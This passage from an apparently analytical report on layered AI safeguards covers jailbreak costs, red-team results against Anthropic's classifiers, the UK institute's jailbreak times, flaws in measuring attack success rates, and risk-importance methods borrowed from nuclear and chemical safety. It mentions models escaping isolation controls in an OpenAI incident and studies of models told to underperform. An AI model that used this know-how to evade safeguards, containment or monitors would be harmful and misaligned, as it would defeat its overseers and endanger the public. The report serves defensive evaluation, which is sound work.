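| A quarter | 5.95 | 0.41 | 2.68 |
| Half | 7.30 | 0.27 | 3.35 |
| All | 10.00 | 0 | 4.70 |

Better security was already the better choice, and it becomes more valuable as more attackers switch. These figures assume that no attacker who meets the better security goes back to A.

Few amateurs could steal a model's weights, though, so they are more likely to try another company's model. In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works on most harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a cost of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. *Introducing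 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of only $24 in Grok's weakest field.

A developer could therefore stop nearly all misuse of its own model but reduce the risk to the public by much less. FAR.AI's figures show that switching would be easy, but not how many people would do it. Some would give up, and others would end up with a model that was less useful to them. The 50% in the example is an assumption, and to get a better figure, a developer would have to find out what people do after it blocks them.

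### What Anthropic's classifiers stopped

Some of the most detailed public measurements of layered safeguards concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these filters on examples that a language model has written from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's message, and another checked the model's reply as it appeared and could stop it partway through.

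In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but this was because a fault in the surrounding software let it keep sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it.

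The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that had got past the model's own refusals, the figure a developer needs to judge what an extra layer adds. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased computing use by 23.7%.

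One version withstood 3,000 hours of human attacks and the other had the low refusal rate, so it would be a mistake to combine their best results. Anthropic has since reported that a participant in a bug bounty programme, which pays people to find faults, found a universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares that generation with three newer designs. In the first, one classifier reads each reply together with the request that led to it. The second saves money by having a small classifier check everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the third, a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity does the first check. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores.

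People tried to break all four designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
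| Request and reply read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a combined score | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. Anthropic estimates that the final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model, which makes the layer easier to keep switched on for everyone.

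The improvement in protection is less certain because the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. A system no better than the first would have about a 12% chance of showing one or none. The tests also differed in which model the classifiers protected, and in some cases in the questions and rewards.

The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design lowered that rate by about a third.

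The final design also supports the earlier argument for choosing layers with different weaknesses. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. Cunningham and colleagues trained all of them on largely the same data, so two layers can differ usefully even when their training data is similar. However, they chose each layer's weight using the same attacks they then used to test the combination, so the results may slightly overstate how well it works.

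How safe a system looks also depends on who attacks it. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a layered system that stopped every conventional attack on one dataset failed in 71% of cases against an attack designed for layered defences. A developer that has only tried conventional attacks can't tell whether its system would also fail against an attack of this kind.

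### How long experts need

The UK institute measures protection by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, they took ten minutes with one leading system, using a weakness that was already public. With another system released six months later, they took more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack.

That is a large improvement, but it applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Basic, widely available attacks broke some other recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and the institute attributes most of the difference in difficulty to how much effort companies put into their defences.

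The 2026 results suggest that strong protection now also covers hacking, at least at OpenAI. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

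OpenAI has since strengthened the model's own refusals. In tests using the company's own set of attacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of the filters and monitoring around the model.

An outsider might need longer to find a jailbreak than the institute's experts did. When the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions, let them read the written reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off some protections. But an attacker can use a jailbreak that somebody else has found and shared, so seven hours of expert work could equip many amateurs until the developer notices and fixes the gap.

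### Which success rates can be compared

The 4.4% for Anthropic's classifiers, the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and the 50% for prompt injection can't meaningfully be used to rank the companies, because they measure different attacks. Anthropic's figure is for attempts to get information about chemical weapons, OpenAI's is for attempts to get forbidden hacking help, and the 50% is for attackers who get ten tries at making a model follow planted instructions.

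Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

The first condition isn't met when attacks get different numbers of tries. In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method counted as successful if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while the older one was judged on a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

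The requests themselves can break the second condition. One widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful requests includes a question about how subscriptions on adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the set's ten requests about political activity to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine gets a high "attack success rate" without necessarily doing anything wrong.

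So can the judge, usually another AI model, that decides which attacks succeeded. If it correctly flags a share t of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then:

measured success rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistake on each, so the measured rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other.

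Judging errors matter most for well-protected systems. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If a new layer cuts attackers' true success rate from 50% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 46.5% to about 3.9%. The fiftyfold improvement looks twelvefold, and more than three quarters of the remaining measured successes are harmless answers that the judge wrongly flagged.

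The fairest comparisons test both systems with the same requests, number of tries, judge and attackers. Anthropic came close by testing the same model with and without classifiers, and found that they cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But the attacks were chosen in advance, and an attacker who knew about the classifiers would choose different ones.

FAR.AI also tested the four models under identical conditions, with 1,500 attacks on each. If none of the 1,500 attacks on a model was a universal jailbreak, then by the rule of three, probably fewer than one in 500 attacks of the same kind would be. This estimate doesn't cover other kinds of attack, and FAR.AI says it has not certified any model as secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in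 which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak.

FAR.AI credits the stronger results to several independent layers working together. That is plausible, but a comparison of four models can't separate the effect of layering from the effect of spending more on each layer.

As *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (2026) points out, a success rate also leaves out the resources an attack takes. It doesn't measure how much the attacker gains either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a scale that covers both. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores each jailbreak from zero to three on the capability it adds, the range of uses it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores zero for added capability if attackers could do the same with existing tools. The scale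 therefore accounts for displacement, since getting past a strong safeguard matters less when a weaker model would have given the same help. The Forum is still taking comments and advises against relying on the draft.

### One strong layer or many weak ones

Oscar Delaney (writing as OscarD, 2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that a developer might do better to spend everything on one strong layer if a skilled attacker can get through several weak ones.

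His main argument is that an intelligent opponent can examine every layer and aim at the weakest point of each. Once an opponent is skilled enough, adding more weak layers barely hinders them. A government's hackers, for instance, could use software flaws that nobody else knows about to get past any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs. Chris Leong, commenting on the post, compares weak layers to six children lined up in front of a tank.

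Whether several weak layers are a better choice than one strong layer depends on the attacker. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a developer has the resources for either three weak layers or one strong one, and that the weak layers fail independently for any given type of attacker.

| Attacker | Chance of beating each weak layer | Chance of beating all three | Chance of beating the strong layer |
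|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 20% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Expert | 95% | 86% | 30% |

The two designs are about equally good against amateurs, but the strong layer is far better against experts. A developer that tested only with amateurs would slightly prefer the design that nearly always fails against an expert.

OscarD also argues that more layers make a system harder to understand. Layers can interfere with one another, which creates new weaknesses and makes mistakes in the argument for safety more likely. In a small example from Anthropic's first test, the classifier correctly flagged the text, but a software fault let the surrounding system send more. He also worries that researchers may build many minor defences because the main problem of aligning very capable AI systems with what people want seems too hard.

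Another commenter, zeshen, objects that safety engineers add barriers because even a very good one can fail, not so that each one can be weaker. OscarD replies that budgets are limited, so money for one layer has to come from another. Both points are fair, but zeshen's applies best where a second layer is cheap. Anthropic's probe costs almost nothing to run, so adding it hardly reduces the budget for other layers.

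OscarD himself gives reasons to keep layers that a skilled attacker could beat. Such layers can delay an attack, use up the attacker's resources and alert the defender. The example of closed accounts shows how useful an alert can be if someone acts on it.

Layers can also make a model less useful to attackers who get through. Cunningham and colleagues tested a model on hard science questions under two attacks that could evade the first-generation classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. An amateur who couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones would get much less from such a model. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

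Perhaps the most important reason is that the argument for the strong layer may be wrong. As with a common cause, the chance of such an error limits how safe the layer can be, however well it works otherwise. Suppose a developer calculates that its strong layer fails once in 1,000 attacks, but there is a 5% chance that the calculation rests on a serious error and the layer doesn't work at all. The overall chance of failure is about 5.1%. Making the strong layer ten times as reliable would lower that only to 5.0%, while adding an independent second layer that fails half the time would lower it to about 2.5%. This works only if the attackers who could exploit the error couldn't also get past the second layer, so OscarD's original objection applies here too.

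For public chatbots, the choice is partly hypothetical, because the UK institute's experts broke every system they tested, and so none of those safeguards could serve as the single strong layer. A developer that needs such a layer today may have to restrict who can use the model at all, which also keeps out most legitimate users.

### Attackers with limited skill

The evidence that layers work is strongest for attackers with little expertise or money. Hundreds of paid participants struggled to break Anthropic's classifiers, and the UK institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. The main ways around this protection are to use jailbreaks that experts share or models with weaker safeguards.

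Even if amateurs eventually get the same help elsewhere, delaying them has value. The institute calls the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use that time to fix software, improve the screening of DNA orders or prepare vaccines. But the buffer may be short. The institute cites estimates that openly available models, whose safeguards users can remove cheaply, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. If the gap is still that size, safeguards on closed models delay amateurs by only months. How much harm this delay prevents is debatable, because it depends on what defenders do with the time.

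### States

A state can pay experts to work for months, so a safeguard that takes seven hours to beat is not a serious obstacle. The institute's own team is the closest available stand-in for such an attacker, and it has always succeeded. But developers gave the team access that a foreign government would normally lack. The team was also trying to get answers out of models, while a state might prefer to steal the weights or train its own model.

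The evidence therefore supports OscarD's claim that filters of today's strength won't stop a state, however many a developer adds. It is less clear whether they would deter one. A government that wants to keep its interest in a weapon secret may avoid a service that records its questions. That is a reasonable argument for monitoring, but the published tests measure how long attackers take to get through, not how often they get caught.

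### AI systems more capable than their overseers

The third kind of opponent is an AI system that works against the safeguards around it. Recent models have some of the necessary skills. The UK institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But the network had no human defenders, and the institute had removed the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks, so the test measured how well the model attacks, not whether layers would have contained it.

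In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, models got around the controls that isolated them, which is more direct evidence that an AI system can defeat real containment. The incident involved one company's set-up with reduced safeguards, so it doesn't show how often a full set of layers would fail.

The institute also tested whether monitors can catch a model that hides its abilities. It instructed models to underperform and tried to detect this from their written output and their internal activity. On small models, the method that used internal activity worked on both easy and hard tasks. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing more complex work. A search of more than 2,700 test transcripts found no model that wrote about planning to underperform without being told to, but the search would have missed a model that had learned to keep such plans out of its writing.

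Beyond this point the case rests on argument. A system more capable than its overseers might find weaknesses in every layer that the designers had missed, and more layers from the same designers might not help. OscarD would therefore much prefer one strong, simple argument that such a system is safe, with steps that people can check. He accepts that such an argument will probably be hard to find, and that even a convincing one could have a flaw. Until someone finds one, developers have to rely on layers they can test only against systems weaker than the ones they worry about.

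## How should the risk reduction from one narrow measure be judged?

To judge a narrow measure, a developer should compare the risk with it to the risk without it, keeping every other safeguard the same. The difference is the measure's marginal risk reduction. It is often much smaller than a developer might expect from the measure's advertised effectiveness, because other safeguards already stop most cases and may miss the same cases that this measure misses.

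### An 80% filter that removes a tenth of the risk

In a hypothetical example, a model carries 100 units of risk before any safeguards, 30 of them from a biological pathway. Existing safeguards stop 75% of the harm on that pathway, which leaves 7.5 units. A supplier then offers a new filter that stopped 80% of attacks when tested alone.

The existing layers already remove 22.5 of the 30 units on the pathway, leaving 7.5. If the filter stops 80% of what is left, it removes 6 units, compared with the 24 it would remove if it were the only layer. If it is weak against the same attacks as the existing layers and stops only 40% of those that get past them, it removes 3 units, or a tenth of the original 30.

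marginal risk reduction = risk that reaches the measure × share of that risk it stops

The 80% and 40% figures can both be accurate, because the supplier measured the first on all attacks, while the second covers only attacks that got past the other layers.

How much credit a measure gets also depends on the order in which the developer counts its safeguards:

| How failures overlap | Counted first | Units credited to existing layers | Units credited to new filter | Total removed |
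|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Existing layers | 22.5 | 6 | 28.5 |
| Independent | New filter | 4.5 | 24 | 28.5 |
| Filter stops 40% of what slips past | Existing layers | 22.5 | 3 | 25.5 |
| Filter stops 40% of what slips past | New filter | 1.5 | 24 | 25.5 |

The order in which the measures are counted changes the credit each one gets but not the total reduction. If the teams behind the existing layers and the new filter each count their own work first, their claims will add up to 46.5 units on a pathway that had only 30 units of risk to begin with.

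A developer deciding whether to buy the filter should measure how much risk it removes when added to the other layers, because those will be there either way. If the developer later considers dropping the old layers to save money, it should measure how much they add to the filter. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, averages each safeguard's added risk reduction over all the orders in which the safeguards could be counted. With overlapping failures, the existing layers get 12 units and the filter gets 13.5. That may be a fair way to divide a bonus between the teams, but it doesn't show what would happen if the developer removed either safeguard.

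### Importance measures from reactor safety

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in deciding which of a reactor's many safety features mattered most. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two measures for the NRC. Risk reduction worth helps engineers choose which features to improve, and risk achievement worth helps them choose which to maintain most carefully. Lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, give the formulas for the probability of an accident. With expected harm in place of that probability, they become:

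risk reduction worth = current risk ÷ risk if the safeguard never failed

risk achievement worth = risk if the safeguard always failed ÷ current risk

Suppose the developer installs the new filter and its failures are independent of the others, so 1.5 units of risk remain on the biological pathway. Theft of the model's weights accounts for another 40 units before safeguards, and computer security stops 95% of that, leaving 2. Hacking accounts for the last 30, and a monitor stops only 20% of that, leaving 24. The total remaining risk is 27.5 units, again on assumed figures.

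| Safeguard | Risk left on its pathway | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New biology filter | 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| Security against theft | 2 | 1.08 | 2.38 |
| Hacking monitor | 24 | 7.86 | 1.22 |

The developer has most to gain from improving the monitor and most to lose if its security lapses. Both measures avoid the problem of counting order, because they change one safeguard and hold all the others fixed. Risk achievement worth also leads directly to the marginal risk reduction:

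marginal risk reduction = (risk achievement worth − 1) × current risk

This gives a risk reduction of 6 units for the filter, 6 for the monitor and 38 for the security. The filter stops 80% of the cases it faces and the monitor only 20%, but they remove the same amount because four times as much risk reaches the monitor.

Haugen and Rausand also describe Birnbaum's measure, which is the risk if a safeguard always failed minus the risk if it never did. For the filter this is 7.5 units, however good the filter is. They suggest starting with rough estimates and then looking for better data on the events that score highest. A developer could use the measure in the same way to choose which safeguard to test next.

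These measures can mislead a developer that looks at one safeguard at a time. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, warns that a group of components may matter even if no single component does. In the example, switching off the new filter would add 6 units and switching off the older biological layers 4.5, but switching off both would add 28.5.

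The committee also warns that gaps in the risk model distort the results, and that the cut-offs for calling a component important are somewhat arbitrary. Where possible, it prefers to calculate how each option changes the overall risk. An AI developer with only a few safeguards can usually follow that advice, though its risk estimates are much rougher than a reactor operator's.

### What counts as a protection layer

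Chemical companies have stricter rules about which safeguards can count toward a risk estimate. In the 1990s they developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simple method that uses cautious, order-of-magnitude estimates. Under the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) procedure, engineers choose one accident scenario, estimate how often it starts, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent protection layer fails when needed. If the resulting accident frequency is too high, they add another layer.

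Suppose a fuel tank begins to overfill once every ten years. An alarm fails one time in ten and an automatic shut-off one time in a hundred, so a spill happens about once in 10,000 years. A company that will accept only one spill in 100,000 years needs another layer that fails at most one time in ten.

A safeguard must pass four tests before it enters this calculation, according to iFactory's *LOPA Layer of Protection Analysis for Oil and Gas Facilities*, a software vendor's guide. It must be specific, meaning able to stop the accident in question, and independent of both whatever started the accident and the other layers. It must also be dependable, with a failure probability that the company can justify and maintain, and auditable, so that someone can check that it still works.

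CCPS has a longer list of seven attributes, including access security and management of change. Primatech, a consultancy, explains that a layer must also act in time and in every operating mode where the accident could happen.

Real analyses often fall short of these rules. After the 2005 explosion at Britain's Buncefield fuel depot, the government scientists Chambers, Wilday and Turner examined how companies had used LOPA to assess the risk of overfilling their tanks. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (2009) covers seven studies in detail. Most used some data that were inappropriate or very uncertain, and some treated dependent failures inconsistently. Only one included a test of how its result would change if an input were different.

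In one of the seven studies, staff watching a tank's level gauge had to shut down the transfer by hand if the level rose too high. A separate alarm would also have relied on staff to do this. The same study set a single risk target of one in a million for environmental, financial and safety risks together, without making clear what the risk was or who faced it. Despite such problems, Chambers and colleagues approved of the consultants' general advice to install highly reliable overfill protection.

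AI developers can adopt several of these tests now by naming the scenario that each safeguard addresses, keeping records for auditors, limiting who can switch a filter off, and retesting it whenever the model changes. The test for independence is useful too, but LOPA applies it too bluntly for AI. Jin points out in *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* that LOPA either assumes a layer is independent or gives it no credit, although many real layers are partly dependent. The overlapping filter in the first example would get no credit for the 3 units it removes. It is better to credit those 3 units, provided the developer has measured the overlap.

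Dependability is much harder to establish. The "one in ten" figure for the alarm in the tank example comes from experience with similar equipment. Nobody has a comparable record of how often AI safeguards fail against real attackers.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems that also uses the beta factor, divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels. The bands below come from itemis, a software company. The middle column is for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and the last column is for functions that act often or all the time.

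| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

This table is easy to misuse for AI. Anthropic's first-generation classifiers let through about 5% of the automated attacks that had beaten the model's own refusals, which falls within the middle column for level 1. But that figure is evidence only about a fixed set of attacks, and the last column fits a public chatbot's filter better because the filter runs constantly. If the filter faced one serious attack an hour (an assumption) and missed 5% of them, it would have 0.05 dangerous failures an hour, 5,000 times the upper limit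 for level 1.

Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, which reproduces text about the standard, explains that engineers can generally show numerically that they have met the standard's targets only for random hardware failures. For software, they usually have to judge qualitatively how carefully people built and checked it.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the same difficulty is worse for AI. Hardware parts wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails because of its design, so it will fail again whenever the same conditions return. Replacing a worn valve with a new one of the same kind restores the protection, but an identical copy of a software filter would fail under the same conditions as the original.

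Some probabilities still make sense for software. A filter may always miss the same messages, but if messages arrive in a predictable mix, a developer can estimate how often it will miss one. Salako and Zhao's calculations treat software in this way. The estimate stops being valid when attackers look for the messages that the filter misses. A developer could still use the bands as targets, as long as it doesn't present a test score as a certified level.

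Khlaaf proposes first describing the conditions in which an AI system should work properly, as makers of self-driving cars do. For a filter, the description might list languages, file types and conversation lengths. The developer would then know when the filter's failure rate no longer applied.

### Seven criteria

Marginal risk reduction depends on several facts that a single effectiveness score does not include. Each criterion below is listed with a question whose answer would settle it and a way to look for that answer.

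| Criterion | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of the total risk lies on pathways the measure can affect? | List the pathways and estimate the risk on each |
| Effectiveness on demand | How many of the cases it will really face does it stop? | Test it with realistic cases and skilled attackers |
| Independence | How many does it stop among those that have beaten the other safeguards? | Test it on those cases alone |
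| Displacement | What do blocked people do next, and how much harm can they still cause? | Follow what happens after a block; test the alternatives |
| Durability | Will it still work on a more capable model? | Repeat the tests on each new model |
| Cost | How much does each unit of risk removed cost, including harm to ordinary users? | Add up money, delay and wrongly blocked requests |
| Visible failure | If it stopped working tonight, who would notice, and when? | Switch it off in a drill or send it known bad cases |

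Displacement lowers the marginal risk reduction, as it did in the earlier two-pathway example. If a quarter of the harm that the new filter blocks moves to an unprotected route, the reduction falls from 3 units to 2.25. If the filter costs $600,000 a year, the supplier's figure of 24 units would make it look cheap at $25,000 a unit, but the developer would actually pay about $267,000 a unit. That could still be worthwhile, but the developer should compare it with the cost of removing a unit in some other way.

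A measure that does better in tests today can reduce risk less over time if its effect fades. Suppose the filter stops 40% of what reaches it today, but each new model, released every six months, halves that share. Over two years it would stop an average of about 19%. A cruder limit on new accounts that stopped 25% throughout would do more good, despite looking worse in this year's tests.

Some failures stay hidden until the next test. Prelectronics, a maker of safety equipment, lists the interval between tests among the main variables in a low-demand system's probability of failure. For faults that nobody notices between tests, a common approximation is:

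share of time out of action ≈ faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2

If a safeguard developed a fault once every ten years and was tested once a year, it would be out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to about 0.4%. A developer can test an AI filter every few minutes by sending it messages that it should block, so this criterion is one of the easiest to satisfy. These tests will reveal that a filter has crashed, but not that a new kind of attack can get past it.

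### Results before and after mitigation

To judge a safeguard, a developer needs to know what the model could do without it. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish test results for the model with and without its safeguards. The "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing, so testing it shows how much harm someone could do after getting round every safeguard. The "post-mitigation" model is the protected version that users get.

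If a model with safeguards gives no help with chemical weapons, it may lack the knowledge or be refusing to share it. That difference matters a great deal if somebody steals the weights. Testing only the model without safeguards doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

Bowen and colleagues distinguish four cases. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe even if the developer publishes its weights. If a model lacks the abilities but tries to comply, it may be safe to release, but the developer should fix its safeguards before building a more capable model. A model that has the abilities but refuses may be safe if the developer keeps it on its own servers with strong security. If a model has the abilities and complies, the developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release.

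They tried the idea on four models from 2024. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They tested refusals by turning some of these into 39 open-ended questions that a separate filter classed as unsafe.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on ability, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10% to 15%. An evaluation of ability alone would have missed this large difference in how well the safeguards worked.

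Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their trial is an illustration. With 39 questions, a 13% compliance rate means five answers, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 27%. They also had no access to the unprotected models, so they measured ability on the released versions. A model that refuses a plain request may still comply when a skilled attacker makes it, so they recommend separately testing how easily people can get round the safeguards.

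One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so it has no reason to test a model's refusals if the unprotected model can't do anything dangerous. Bowen and colleagues reply that those tests show whether the safeguards will be ready when a later model can do something dangerous. Another objection is that an unprotected version is tempting to steal. They agree that this is a risk but think strict access controls can manage it.

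To find the marginal effect of one measure, the developer also needs a test with that measure turned off and every other safeguard running. Without this test, the two sets of results in the example with overlapping failures would show risk on the biological pathway falling from 30 units to 4.5, but not that the new filter accounted for only 3 units of that reduction.

### What a quantitative risk model adds

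Even a full set of test results doesn't show how much risk an AI model poses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats scores for an AI model's abilities as inputs to a risk model, not its output. A score of 75% on a chemistry test doesn't show how many people would try to make a weapon, how many would succeed with the model's help, or how many others they would hurt.

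Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as setting out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of each step, allowing for how the steps affect one another. Where data are missing, experts can supply estimates, preferably through a structured process that trains them to judge probabilities well. Modellers can then use Bayesian methods to update those estimates as test results arrive.

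The model can also show how uncertain the answer is. In the example, suppose the pathway carries between 10 and 50 units, the existing layers miss between 10% and 50% of it, and the new filter stops between 20% and 80% of what they miss. The filter could then remove anywhere from 0.2 to 20 units.

Such extreme combinations are unlikely, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from each range thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely and the draws are independent, the filter removes between about 1 and 11 units in nine runs out of ten. A developer choosing between this filter and a measure that reliably removes 15 units could decide without more data. If the alternative removes 4 units, the developer needs better data and should look first for data that could change its choice.

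The result is only as reliable as its inputs, and people tend to trust a precise number too much. Touzet and colleagues warn that treating phishing attempts as independent would lead a model to underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in, because attackers learn from their failures. They also find that published scenarios usually cover one kind of risk and often leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

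The main benefit of a risk model for a narrow measure is that the measure's supporters have to write down which step it affects and what they assume about the other steps, so critics can dispute a particular number. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to model systemic risks, but Touzet and colleagues consider such modelling to be at an early stage.

### A question test, a filter and DNA screening

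A hypothetical developer is choosing another safety measure for the biological pathway, where 7.5 units of risk remain after the existing layers. It could run a test of 300 biology questions, install an output filter, or help suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. Every number in this table is an assumption.

| Measure | Units it can act on | Share it stops | Share of blocked harm that moves elsewhere | Net reduction in units |
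|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology question test | 7.5 | None directly | None | 0.3, through later decisions |
| Output filter | 7.5 | 40% | A quarter | 2.25 |
| DNA synthesis screening | 4.5 | 50% | A third | 1.5 |

The question test reduces risk only if someone acts on its result. The estimate of 0.3 units is based on a 10% chance that the result persuades the developer to add a safeguard that removes 3 units of risk. The test could also increase risk. If the model has a 90% chance of passing, and a pass would lead the developer to cancel another safeguard that would have removed 0.5 units, the expected loss of 0.45 units would outweigh the gain.

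The test is cheap, but it is becoming less useful because newer models increasingly pass such exams. Its failures are also hard to notice, because a dangerous model that it misses looks the same as a safe one.

The output filter has the best evidence for both its effectiveness and its low cost. If it stopped 95% of what reached it, as Anthropic's classifiers did in automated tests, it would remove about 7.1 of the 7.5 units. The table uses 40% because this developer's existing layers include a filter and experts can get past such filters. No measurement supports the assumed displacement of a quarter, though FAR.AI's prices for breaking rival models make some displacement likely.

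DNA screening covers less of the pathway. It can't help if an attacker obtains a pathogen without ordering DNA, so the table is based on the assumption that screening affects only 60% of the 7.5 units. A blocked customer might also find a supplier that doesn't screen. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well measures of this kind work against harms from AI, so the 50% is a guess.

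Screening's great strength is that it works independently of the chatbot's safeguards. Someone who tricks a chatbot with an unusual phrasing still has to place an order, and the phrasing won't help them with the supplier. Screening also applies to attackers whichever model they used, including those who switched models after a filter blocked them. If five developers had models with the same remaining risk, screening would remove 7.5 units across all five, while the output filter would still protect only one. A developer that counts only its own model's risk will therefore undervalue screening.

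It is less certain how long screening will stay effective. Better AI tools for biological design might help an attacker produce a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble any on a supplier's list. Regulators could check for this weakness, and for suppliers that have quietly stopped screening, by placing test orders that a working system should refuse.

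## How do release decisions use partial evidence?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to base the decision on many narrow test results. The most disciplined way to do this is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case makes the developer write down what else must be true before the results can justify a release, though it doesn't make any test broader.

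Six UK industries already use safety cases, according to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition that requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. A list of passed tests wouldn't meet this definition, because readers would have to guess how the results establish safety.

### From test results to an argument

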